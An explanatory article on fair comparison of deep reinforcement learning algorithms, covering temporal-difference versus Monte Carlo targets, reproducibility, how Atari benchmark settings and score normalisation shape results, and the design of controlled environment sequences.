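# Comparing deep reinforcement learning algorithms fairly: controlled environments and Atari benchmarks

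## What it means to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in a simulated task, called the environment. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions or makes predictions, so the agent can learn from raw images.

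Since the mid-2010s, researchers have usually compared deep reinforcement learning algorithms by the scores their agents reach on Atari 2600 video games, run through software called the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). A higher score shows that one set of trained agents played better than another, but not why, or whether the ranking would hold on a different task. Some researchers therefore build environments for comparison and change one property at a time. In *TD or Not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) did this for the choice between temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning, one of the oldest in the field. Both methods train an agent to predict its future rewards, but they adjust its predictions towards different target values.

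### Returns and values

Take an agent in a maze that earns 1 for every health kit it picks up and 0 otherwise, a cut-down version of the task that Amiranashvili and colleagues used. One episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, lasts five steps here and brings these rewards:

$$r_0=0,\quad r_1=1,\quad r_2=0,\quad r_3=0,\quad r_4=1.$$

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Over long episodes that sum can become very large, so practitioners rein it in, either with a discount or with a cut-off:

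$$G_t^{\gamma}=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i \qquad\qquad G_t^{\tau}=\sum_{i=t}^{t+\tau}r_i$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode. The discounted return, on the left, multiplies each reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With $\gamma=0.9$, the return from step 0 is $0.9+0.9^4=1.556$. Kevin Murphy, in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets $\gamma$ as an assumption that the episode will end at the next step with probability $1-\gamma$. Under this interpretation, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ looks roughly ten steps ahead, and one with $\gamma=0.99$ looks roughly a hundred.

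The finite-horizon return, on the right, counts rewards in full up to the cut-off and excludes later ones. In Amiranashvili and colleagues' definition, a horizon of $\tau$ includes $\tau+1$ rewards, so $\tau=2$ gives $0+1+0=1$ and the second kit doesn't count. The two returns are different goals, which is easy to forget when comparing agents. Training with $\tau=2$ doesn't reward an agent for planning to reach a kit four steps away, even if the experimenter later scores the agent on the total number of kits.

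A value function $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ under its policy. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. Nobody knows either function in advance, so the agent estimates them, and in deep reinforcement learning the estimates are the outputs of a neural network.

How accurate those estimates can be depends partly on what the agent sees. If it sees everything about the current state that affects what happens next, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), also called fully observable. If it sees only part of this information, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A first-person maze is partially observable because two corridors can look identical but require opposite turns. The usual remedy is to give the network some recent history. Amiranashvili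 and colleagues gave it the four latest frames in Atari games, but in their mazes they gave it only the current image and a few readings, such as the agent's health.

### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets

Training nudges an estimate towards a target,

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\eta\,\bigl[\text{target}-V(s_t)\bigr],$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. In Monte Carlo (MC) learning the target is the return that the agent went on to receive, either $G_t^{\gamma}$ or $G_t^{\tau}$. In temporal-difference (TD) learning the target takes $n$ real rewards and lets the current estimate stand in for the rest:

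$$\text{target}_n=\gamma^{n}\,V(s_{t+n})+\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{\,j}\,r_{t+j}.$$

The number $n$ is the rollout length, and researchers call the practice of training one estimate on another bootstrapping. Suppose that partway through training the estimates are $V(s_1)=1.0$, $V(s_2)=0.5$, $V(s_3)=0.6$ and $V(s_4)=0.8$. The possible targets for the starting state are then:

| $n$ | Real rewards, discounted | Share from the estimate | Target |
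|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 1.305 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.729 × 0.6 = 0.437 | 1.337 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.656 × 0.8 = 0.525 | 1.425 |
| 5 | 1.556 | 0 (episode over) | 1.556 |

When $n$ is 5 or more, the TD target covers the whole episode, so it needs no value estimate and equals the Monte Carlo target for the discounted return. TD and Monte Carlo are therefore two ends of one scale, and an experimenter can move between them by changing only $n$. The finite-horizon target of 1 is not on this scale because it is defined for a different return.

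Each target in the table is below 1.556 by exactly $\gamma^n$ times the error in the estimate it uses. At $n=1$, for example, the estimate was 1.0, but the agent collected a discounted return of 1.729 from step 1 onwards. The error is therefore 0.729, and the gap is $0.9\times0.729=0.656$.

The Monte Carlo target of 1.556 comes from a single episode, so it isn't enough to show that Monte Carlo is the better choice. Suppose the second kit appears at random in half of all episodes. The true value of the starting state is then 1.228, and the Monte Carlo target is either 0.900 or 1.556. It is always off by 0.328, but the errors are equally likely to be high or low, so they cancel over many episodes. The one-step TD target is 0.328 too low in every episode, and more episodes do not help until $V(s_1)$ itself improves. Statisticians call the scatter variance and the one-sided error bias. Real returns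 can add up dozens of random rewards, so the variance can be much larger than in this example. An intermediate $n$ accepts some variance and some bias. A short horizon can avoid both. With $\tau=2$, the Monte Carlo target is 1 whether or not the second kit appears, so it has no scatter and inherits no error from a value estimate, but the goal no longer includes that kit.

TD and Monte Carlo also propagate rewards back to earlier states at different speeds. If all the estimates start at zero and the episode runs once, one-step TD changes only the estimates for $s_1$ and $s_4$, the states from which the agent reached a kit. Later episodes have to carry the information back one state at a time. Monte Carlo with the discounted return changes all five estimates after the first episode, but it has to wait for the end of the episode or the horizon, whereas $n$-step TD can make its first update after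 $n$ steps. Partial observability probably favours Monte Carlo. If two corridors look alike and share one inaccurate estimate, TD spreads the error to the states that lead to them, while Monte Carlo avoids this because its targets don't contain estimates.

### DQN, Rainbow, A3C and PPO

Most comparisons involve one of four algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network, 2015) learns $Q$ with one-step TD targets, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which estimate future reward using the value of the next action that the network rates highest. It trains on random samples of past experience and computes targets with an older, frozen copy of the network, because training can become unstable when the targets come from the network's own latest output. Rainbow (2018) makes six additions to DQN, including three-step targets and more frequent replay of experience that the network predicted badly.

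*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy, the actor, alongside a value estimate, the critic. A3C raises the probability of an action that turned out better than the critic predicted. The difference is called the advantage. With $V(s_0)=0.7$ and the five-step target of 1.556, it is 0.856. A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel instead of keeping a store of experience. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) is also an actor-critic method. It uses each batch of experience for several updates and removes the incentive to move the policy far from the one that collected the batch.

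A score gap between DQN and A3C could come from the rollout length, the separate policy, or the use of parallel agents instead of stored experience. Rainbow makes six changes to DQN, and a gap between those two could come from any one of them or from a combination.

### Getting the same result again

Before asking why one algorithm beat another, it is worth asking whether it would do so again, and "again" can mean several things.

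Running the same code twice does not necessarily give the same result. Training starts from random numbers, and A3C adds another source of variation. Its parallel threads update shared network weights without waiting for one another, so the order of the updates depends on the machine's timing. Fixing the random seed therefore does not make an A3C run fully reproducible.

*Does an independent implementation give the same result?* Amiranashvili and colleagues wrote their own A3C and compared its scores with the published ones. On the game BeamRider, theirs scored 7,190, while Mnih and colleagues had reported 13,236. The published score was the average of the best five of fifty runs with different learning rates, while the new one was the average of three runs at a single rate. Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference, since tiny changes in the learning rate greatly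 affect BeamRider scores. That is plausible, but the new runs were also shorter (60 million steps against 80 million). They count BeamRider as the only significant discrepancy for A3C, which seems too lenient, since their implementation scored 20.6 on Pong against the published 11.4.

One test of a comparison is whether its conclusion survives reasonable changes of setup, even if the scores change. In 2017, Dosovitskiy and Koltun reported that an agent built on Monte Carlo prediction beat A3C in three-dimensional first-person tasks. Amiranashvili and colleagues got much better results from A3C on the same tasks, which they credit to using rollouts of 20 steps instead of 5 and giving the network extra readings. Their Monte Carlo agent still won, by 84.4 to 70.8 on a navigation task and 35.9 to 22.1 on a battle task, but the size of the original margin was partly due to the earlier A3C setup.

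*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) opens by warning that popular algorithms are sensitive to implementation details and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), and that common practice yields weak statistical evidence.

A result can pass all of these checks and still be misleading. An experiment has internal validity if the difference it found comes from the cause that the experimenter names, and not from a confound, which is something else that changed along with that cause. For example, a comparison in which a bug handicaps one algorithm has no internal validity, even if the result reproduces on every machine. An experiment has external validity if its finding holds beyond the particular tasks, settings and agents tested.

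In the maze example, one-step TD with $\gamma=0.9$ and Monte Carlo with $\tau=2$ differ in both bootstrapping and their goal, so a gap between them is not evidence about bootstrapping alone. The main comparison in *TD or Not TD* has the same problem, because the Monte Carlo agent predicts finite-horizon returns and the TD agents predict discounted ones. Amiranashvili and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem by varying only the rollout length of the TD agents.

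### Competitive and scientific testing

The complaint that comparisons show which algorithm won but not why is older than deep reinforcement learning. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, made it about search and optimisation algorithms. He called the usual practice competitive testing, in which researchers run a new algorithm against known ones on standard problems and publish if it wins. Hooker thought such comparisons were hard to make fair. Differences between machines are the smallest obstacle. Nobody can say how much tuning is legitimate, or how much the rival algorithm should get. The choice of standard problems can also bias the comparison, because a problem typically enters the literature in a paper whose new algorithm solves it well, and later algorithms must then do well on the same problems to be published. Above all, designers put every clever technique they can think of into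 a competing algorithm, so the result rarely shows which technique made it win.

Hooker's alternative was scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments to find out why and when an algorithm works. In his worked example, he and a co-author, Vinay, studied programs that decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. These programs set one variable to true and then to false, simplify what remains, and repeat. Hooker and Vinay compared rules for picking the next variable, using deliberately plain programs so that nothing else would mask the rule's effect. One hypothesis was that good rules lead to subproblems that probably have a solution, but experiments refuted its predictions. The results did match the predictions of another hypothesis, that good rules simplify the subproblems as much as possible. The programs did not match the best published running times, so by competitive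 standards the study had contributed nothing.

Hooker wanted the same treatment for test problems. The experimenter lists the factors that might affect performance, chooses several levels for each, and generates a set of problems for every combination. These problems are deliberately designed to isolate the effects of the factors, so they are likely to differ from real ones. The hardest step is choosing the factors, and Hooker warned that a random generator may almost never produce the structures that make practical problems easy or hard.

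In Hooker's view, fair comparison would be a "nonproblem" if experimenters counted the steps of a search, which do not depend on the machine or on coding skill, and treated tuning as one more factor to vary. This is harder in deep reinforcement learning, where experimenters usually measure the score of a trained agent. That score depends on both tuning and code, and testing each combination of factor levels requires full training runs. Amiranashvili and colleagues trained each of their models for 60 million steps.

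Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied Hooker's distinction to reinforcement learning, though they acknowledge that the question in their own experiment was competitive. Researchers usually ask whether an algorithm can beat others on particular tasks, with tuning allowed. Jordan and colleagues instead asked which algorithms do well across many environments with little or no tuning, and they drew the hyperparameters at random. With good settings, all the algorithms performed close to optimally. With random settings, the differences were large, and PPO had the lowest overall score of the eleven entrants, though the uncertainty was so wide that its true rank could have been anywhere from third to last. How an algorithm compares with its rivals can therefore depend on which of these reasonable questions researchers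 ask. The fifteen environments were far simpler than Atari, so these results don't establish how PPO compares there.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, argued that scientific testing should become a primary way of experimenting in reinforcement learning. They argued that a reliable ranking takes far more training runs than most groups can carry out and, like Hooker, that a ranking leaves readers to guess why one algorithm did better than another. As an example of scientific testing, they compared exploration methods in a small grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 placed ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 placed seventeen steps away. They chose a simple environment to keep confounds out. Besides the return, they measured how far each agent's value function was from the best achievable one across all states. Agents that began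 some episodes in rarely visited states improved their behaviour over more of the grid than the others did. None of the agents got close to the optimum. Jordan and colleagues suspect this was because the step size never shrank, which a further experiment could check.

Jordan and colleagues still see a role for benchmarks in checking that an idea works outside the controlled setting. The simple environment provides internal validity, and the benchmark is supposed to provide some external validity. This only works if the benchmark represents the tasks people care about reasonably well, and Hooker's account of how problems get into benchmarks is a reason to doubt that any fixed collection does, including Atari games.

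## How an Atari score is produced and what it mixes together

Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) in 2013. It connects an agent to Stella, an Atari 2600 emulator. The agent sends a joystick action, Stella advances the game, and the ALE returns the new screen, the change in the player's score (which serves as the reward) and whether the game is over. Around sixty games are in regular use.

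The benchmark is popular for good reasons. Everyone can run the same games, and the games are varied. Commercial designers made them for people to enjoy, long before deep reinforcement learning existed, so the designers weren't trying to favour any algorithm. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, call the games free of experimenter's bias for this reason. This partly answers Hooker's complaint about the choice of test problems. The DQN paper set a training length of 200 million frames in 2015, and many later papers kept it, so a new agent can be compared with a decade of scores.

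Those scores are comparable only if the agents faced the same task, and an Atari game can be set up in many ways. For example, Amiranashvili and colleagues trained a finite-horizon Monte Carlo agent that scored 12,708 on the submarine game Seaquest. That score depends on about a dozen choices made between running the emulator and reporting the result.

### Frames and actions

A frame is one screen image, and the console draws sixty per second. With a frame skip of 4, the usual setting since 2015, the ALE repeats each action for four frames, so the agent decides fifteen times a second. This reduces the computation needed for training but makes the agent's control coarser. It also means that any number of steps in an algorithm covers more playing time. The hundred or so steps that an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ looks ahead cover 1.7 seconds of play without skipping and 6.7 seconds with a skip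 of 4. The Monte Carlo agent's longest horizon, 32 steps, covers 2.1 seconds of Seaquest.

The frame skip is easy to get wrong. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) used a version of the ALE that already skips four frames and added a layer of code that skips by four again, so their agent held each action for 16 frames, more than a quarter of a second. They disclose this and warn that comparing their agent's 10 million decisions with other agents' 50 million does not show that their method needs less data.

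The Atari hardware drew some objects only on every other frame, so the software merges the last two frames of each skip. It then shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gives the network the latest four pictures, a practice known as frame stacking. The stack shows motion that a single picture can't, such as which way the ball is moving in Pong. It reaches back less than a quarter of a second, so the agent gets no information about earlier events unless they left a trace on the screen.

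Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, measured how these settings affect DQN on five games, with five runs per setting. Both the frame skip and the number of stacked frames strongly affected the scores. Castro takes this as a sign that the ALE is only partially observable. The stacking result supports this, since older frames would add little if the agent already saw the whole state. The frame skip result is weaker evidence, because a different skip changes how often the agent acts and how far ahead it looks, which could change the score even in a fully observable game.

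Another option sets which actions the agent can choose from. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the fire button, which makes 18 actions. Many games treat some of these as identical. In Phoenix, for example, "left", "up-left" and "down-left" all move the player left. Most libraries therefore give the agent a minimal action set by default, which has eight actions in Phoenix. With the full set, the agent has to learn which actions are duplicates, and random exploration favours moves that several actions produce. Castro found that this choice could also change DQN's scores considerably.

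### Random starts and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so each game always starts in the same state and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2015 that an algorithm of this kind could match the best scores at the time.

The DQN paper addressed this by starting each episode with a random number of "no-ops", up to 30 steps on which the agent does nothing. This creates at most 31 different openings, after which the game is as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues instead recommended sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the agent's previous action in place of the new one with a default probability of 0.25. If a memorised sequence changes action fifty times, the chance that all fifty changes happen on time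 is $0.75^{50}$, or about one in 1.8 million, but an agent that responds to the screen can correct for a late move.

Much less randomness than this can disrupt an agent that has memorised its moves. In an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that Machado and colleagues reproduce, random actions on one frame in 200 were enough.

Sticky actions can also make a game harder for agents that do watch the screen, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that most research with sticky actions still uses the minimal action set, an older practice that builds in knowledge of the particular game and should make the game easier.

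### Rewards and lost lives

Point values vary widely between games, so most agents since DQN have trained on clipped rewards, where anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below −1 counts as −1. This lets one learning rate work across all the games. The results table, however, reports the game's own points. An agent trained on clipped rewards treats two rewards of 1 point as worth more than a single reward of 1,000, which lowers its reported score. Clipping has no effect in Pong, where every point is worth 1.

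Discounting causes a similar mismatch, because agents learn to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, but the reported score is an undiscounted sum. Castro asks researchers to state the discount factors they use for training and evaluation.

Many games give the player several lives, and a training episode can end with each lost life or only when the game is over. Suppose an agent is about to lose its first life and would go on to earn 100 points with the others. The target for the fatal move is close to 100 if the episode continues, but 0 if the lost life ends it. Ending episodes with each lost life can teach an agent to avoid dying, and the DQN team did this in training. Bellemare and colleagues later noted that it can also lower performance. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because counting lives relies on game-specific information.

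In Castro's experiments, this option also had a large effect on DQN. Among the standard software libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium continue the episode after a lost life by default, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it. Two researchers who both run "DQN on Atari" with default settings can therefore train their agents on different tasks without realising it.

The option matters especially when comparing TD and Monte Carlo, because it determines where returns stop. Amiranashvili and colleagues suspect that trouble with final states partly explains their Monte Carlo agent's weak Atari results. They report the frame skip and the image size but not whether a lost life ended an episode, so a reader would have to check the code.

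### Training length and the choice of score

The first ALE experiments trained each agent for a fixed number of episodes. In many games a better player survives longer, so agents that improved early received more training data. Researchers now measure training in frames or decisions instead, and these two units are easy to confuse.

| Training | Decisions | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
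| Atari 100K benchmark | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.9 hours |
| Pham and colleagues | 10 million | 160 million | 31 days |
| Usual length since DQN | 50 million | 200 million | 39 days |
| Amiranashvili and colleagues | 60 million | 240 million | 46 days |

Performance goes up and down during training, so researchers also have to decide which part of the learning curve to report. The DQN team tested their agent at intervals and reported the best version's score. Machado and colleagues object that this hides instability. On Centipede, a simpler method without a neural network reached a high score early and then lost most of it. A table of best scores would show only the peak.

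They also point out that the best of many noisy measurements is biased upwards. The figure of 12,708 comes from such a selection. Amiranashvili and colleagues tested each agent 24 times during training, over 200 episodes each time, and averaged the best result from each of three runs. If 24 results are normally distributed around a constant level, the best is on average almost two standard deviations above it. An agent that averages 2,000 points with a standard deviation of 100 would then get a reported score of about 2,200, and one with the same average and a standard deviation of 500 would get nearly 3,000. Retesting the chosen version would remove whatever part of this increase came from luck in the first test.

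Machado and colleagues proposed averaging scores over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Recent papers have moved towards averaging results from late in training, but over different windows. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses the final 10% of training, *ANO* (2026) uses the final 2%, and *Deep Double Q-learning* uses the last three evaluations.

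### From points to a human-normalised score

A Seaquest score in the thousands and a Pong score between −21 and 21 can't be averaged as they stand. Researchers first convert each to a human-normalised score:

$$\text{human-normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0 on this scale and the reference human scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual references for Seaquest as 68.4 points for random play and 42,054.7 for the human. The Monte Carlo agent's 12,708 points therefore become

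$$\frac{12{,}708-68.4}{42{,}054.7-68.4}=0.30.$$

"Human" here means a games tester the DQN team employed. Papers use more than one set of human reference scores. The list above gives 7,127.7 points for a human on Alien, while *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) gives 6,371.3. An agent that scores 3,000 on Alien gets a normalized score of 0.40 with the first reference and 0.45 with the second.

The conversion also gives some games far more influence than others. In the second list, random play on the basketball game Double Dunk scores −18.6 and the human scores −16.4, a gap of 2.2 points. An agent that draws the game, with a score of 0, therefore gets a normalised score of 8.5. In Private Eye, the gap between random and human play is more than 60,000 points.

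A few games like Double Dunk can dominate the mean. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an agent called LBC whose mean score is 11,236% of the human reference, which comes from one games tester. When scores are instead measured against human world records and capped on each game, LBC's mean is 76.67%, still some way below the best human players.

The median, the score of the middle game, is insensitive to such extremes, but it also doesn't reflect the size of gains and losses on other games. The mean and median can rank algorithms differently. In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), R2D2 beats PPO on the mean over 56 games (6.31 to 4.47) but loses on the median (1.32 to 1.73). Many recent papers also report the interquartile mean, a compromise between the two.

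### The choice of games

Few papers use every available game, because each game needs its own training runs. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on several subsets of games and found that the ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another. The choice of games should be even more likely to affect the ranking of algorithms that perform more similarly.

Pham and colleagues' results show how the choice of games can change a median score. Their method, which adds a reward bonus to PPO, has a median human-normalised score of 148.4% over 49 games, but 127.5% over all 56 games they ran. They feature the higher figure because only those 49 games have published scores for all the rival algorithms, which is a fair reason.

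A median can move this far because it depends only on the one or two games in the middle. With 49 games, it is the 25th score from the bottom. Adding seven weak results moves it to between the old 21st and 22nd scores. Pham and colleagues trained only one agent per game for these figures, and they call the drop a reason to be cautious when comparing results across papers.

Selection can also be built into a benchmark. The Atari 100K benchmark uses 26 games. According to Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, its creators chose games on which either their own new method or Rainbow did well. The set as a whole therefore has designer bias, even though the individual games don't. Game sets can also differ for practical reasons. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses 56 of the standard 57 games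 because its software version lacks Surround.

One safeguard is to develop an algorithm on some games and judge it on others, as the ALE's creators originally proposed. Another is to report results for every game. *Short-to-Long* (2026) used five games for development, held out the other 52, and reports the change on each of the 57. Its method improved scores on 40 of them, and the median improvement was 0.049 on the human-normalised scale. The gain is therefore widespread but mostly small, which a single average would not show. The published total still includes the five development games.

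### 100,000 interactions or 200 million frames

Many researchers now test on Atari 100K, where an agent learns from under two hours of play. They usually compare new methods for this benchmark with algorithms that did well after 200 million frames of training, assuming that a strong algorithm is strong at any training length. Korkmaz tested this assumption by running seven algorithms related to DQN at both lengths.

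Three of them, C51, QRDQN and IQN, predict a whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The dueling network, an older and simpler design from 2016, estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. The results after 100,000 interactions were:

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
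| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network's median is more than twice any other algorithm's and more than four times IQN's. The reputation of distributional methods came from results at 200 million frames, and the algorithms rank differently in Korkmaz's learning curves for that length than in this table.

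How much of the reversal remains depends on which average is used. On the mean, the dueling network falls to third, slightly behind Double Q-learning and C51, but it still clearly beats IQN and QRDQN. The evidence that short training reverses the order is therefore good for IQN and QRDQN but weaker for C51. Korkmaz also took the short-run hyperparameters from a paper whose method, DrQ, builds on the dueling network, so they may have favored the dueling network.

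DrQ, which trains on slightly altered copies of the screen images, had a reported gain of 82% over a version of Rainbow adapted to short training. Korkmaz found a gain of 11% over the plain dueling network. When Korkmaz used scores from a later reimplementation of DrQ, the dueling network was 15% ahead. Most of DrQ's apparent benefit therefore came from the choice of baseline, which had seemed right because of the assumption about training length.

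Korkmaz also offers a theoretical reason why rankings should change. It concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best possible policy. For value estimates that are linear in $d$ features, earlier work by Zanette and colleagues found that the best achievable regret after $K$ episodes grows roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K,$$

leaving out the episode length and logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal{I}$ measures the error that remains because the features can't represent the values exactly. The first term is the cost of learning many weights, and the second is the cost of a model that is too simple.

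Suppose a small model has $d=16$ and $\mathcal{I}=0.05$, and a large one has $d=100$ and $\mathcal{I}=0.001$. After 20,000 episodes the formula gives about 6,300 for the small model and 14,300 for the large one, where lower is better. After a million episodes it gives 216,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now ahead. The formula shows that a ranking can reverse without a bug or bad luck. However, deep networks aren't linear models, and treating a distributional algorithm as a "larger" model is only an analogy.

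### Five games and three algorithms

Amiranashvili and colleagues ran five Atari games mainly to check their code against published scores, which is a good use of a shared benchmark. They tested the finite-horizon Monte Carlo agent, an agent that learns action values from 20-step TD targets (20-step Q), and A3C with 20-step rollouts. The table gives the game scores, with human-normalised scores in brackets for four games. The reference scores for Seaquest and Pong come from the first list above, and those for Frostbite and BeamRider come from the second.

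| Game | Monte Carlo | 20-step Q | 20-step A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 12,708 (0.30) | 4,276 (0.10) | 2,021 (0.05) |
| Pong | −4.2 (0.47) | 8.9 (0.84) | 20.6 (1.17) |
| Frostbite | 1,311 (0.30) | 3,875 (0.92) | 202 (0.03) |
| BeamRider | 1,839 (0.11) | 9,088 (0.60) | 7,190 (0.47) |
| Space Invaders | 1,221 | 1,888 | 1,952 |

Monte Carlo scores about three times as high as 20-step Q on Seaquest, but lower than 20-step Q on the other four games. Its normalised score is still higher on Pong than on Seaquest, because the human reference score on Seaquest is so high.

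The mean and the median rank A3C and Monte Carlo differently, even in this small table. Over the four games with normalised scores, A3C has the higher mean (0.43 against 0.29), but Monte Carlo has the higher median (0.30 against 0.26). Adding Space Invaders would put A3C ahead on both, since its score there exceeds the usual human reference of roughly 1,650.

Amiranashvili and colleagues count Atari among the domains where TD learning has the advantage. The table supports this for 20-step Q but not for TD learning in general, because the two TD agents score very differently. On Frostbite, 20-step Q scores 19 times as much as A3C, and Monte Carlo scores between them. Rollout length can't explain the gap between the two TD agents, since it is 20 for both.

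The table also can't explain why Monte Carlo does well on Seaquest and badly on Pong. *AtariBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models play Atari, sorts its games by the main skill they require, the number of objectives, the directions of movement, how often rewards arrive, visual complexity and tempo. Pong and Seaquest differ in most of these ways. In Pong, the agent moves one paddle up and down and gets a reward of 1 or −1 only when a player misses the ball. In Seaquest, the agent has several lives and steers a submarine in all directions, shooting at many enemies for immediate points, rescuing divers and surfacing for oxygen when it has to.

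Any of these differences could favour Monte Carlo. Quick rewards suit an agent that looks only two seconds ahead, while in Pong the winning stroke can come well before the point. Seaquest's busier screen might also favour Monte Carlo, if training on real returns helps a network learn to process images. The way the two games end could also be the cause. These explanations predict different results on other tasks, but each fits the result on these two games.

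Monte Carlo came first on only one of the five games, Seaquest, so any property or combination of properties that sets Seaquest apart from the other four fits the result equally well. Testing all sixty games would help somewhat, because a researcher could then look for correlations between Monte Carlo's advantage and, say, the frequency of rewards. But games with frequent rewards may also tend to have more objects on the screen or more lives, and nobody chose the games so that these properties would vary independently. To test whether delay is the cause, an experimenter would need two versions of Seaquest that differ only in how long the points take to arrive.

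## Building a sequence of environments that differ in one factor

To build a controlled sequence, an experimenter takes one base task and varies one property of it, called the factor. Each value of the factor, called a level, gives one environment. Two versions of Seaquest that differ only in when the points arrive would be the smallest possible sequence. The experimenter trains the competing algorithms at every level and looks at how the gap in their performance changes.

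### Choosing the base task, the factor and the levels

The base task has to be easy to edit. Amiranashvili and colleagues used ViZDoom, research software built on the first-person shooter Doom, because its map editors let them script their own rules. In their base task, health gathering, the agent walks through a maze that contains 16 health kits and loses 6 units of health every 8 steps. Each kit restores 20 units, up to a maximum health of 100, and earns a reward of 1, which is the only reward in the task. When the agent takes a kit, a new one appears at a random place. An episode lasts 525 steps, about a minute of game time, unless the agent dies first. The reported score is the agent's health at the end of the episode, not the number of kits collected.

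These numbers determine the difficulty. The agent loses 0.75 units of health per step, so one kit lasts just under 27 steps, and the agent needs about 20 kits per episode to keep its health steady.

It also helps if the base task has few other ways to go wrong. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compared TD and Monte Carlo agents that move boxes to target squares on a grid. They started from the puzzle game Sokoban but removed the walls and let the agent lift boxes instead of pushing them, so no move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Because grid positions are discrete, they can check exactly whether an agent has been in a given state before. Such a task can still have many states. Three boxes on a 4 by 4 grid have only 560 arrangements, but eight boxes on a 5 by 5 grid have more than a million.

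"Difficulty" is too vague to be the one factor that differs between environments. *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016) tested agents on four Doom scenarios of increasing difficulty. The first is a square room full of health kits, and the second is a maze that also contains poison vials the agent has to avoid. The paper's Monte Carlo agent, Direct Future Prediction, tied with A3C in the room and beat it by 84.1 to 59.3 in the maze. Either the walls or the vials could be responsible, so the result doesn't show which property of the task favours Monte Carlo.

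### Keeping everything else the same

Ideally, the maze, the agent's inputs, the network, the amount of training and the scoring method all stay the same from level to level. Amiranashvili and colleagues also kept the hyperparameters fixed after tuning them on some of the environments.

Changing one property often changes others as a side effect. Removing health kits is meant to make rewards rarer, but it also makes it harder for the agent to survive. Amiranashvili and colleagues therefore slowed the loss of health from 6 units every 8 steps to 3 in the maze with four kits and 2 in the maze with two. The loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of kits. This is sensible because the distance to the nearest randomly placed kit is roughly inversely proportional to that square root, so with a quarter of the kits, the nearest one is about twice as far away.

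This correction has its own side effect, because poor agents get longer episodes in the sparser mazes. An agent that starts with full health and finds nothing survives for about 133 steps in the base maze, 267 with four kits and 400 with two. Removing every side effect is probably impossible, but an experimenter can list them and consider whether any could have produced the result.

Each algorithm also has to train from scratch at each level. Training an agent at one level and testing it at another instead measures how well it copes with change. Bortkiewicz and colleagues set out to measure this. They train agents to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the board, then test them on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. An agent can pass by combining two moves it has practised separately, an ability known as stitching that researchers usually credit to TD learning. The Monte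 Carlo agents could stitch too. TD agents were slightly better overall, but the gap between the two methods was clearly smaller than the gap between small and large networks.

They also point out a confound in this test. On the way to the opposite quarter, an agent may leave its boxes spread over several quarters, an arrangement that never occurred in training. It may then fail because the state is unfamiliar, not because it can't combine moves. Training agents from scratch at each level largely avoids this problem but takes a lot of compute. In Amiranashvili and colleagues' study, training five agents three times at each of five reward delays comes to 75 runs, or 4.5 billion steps in total.

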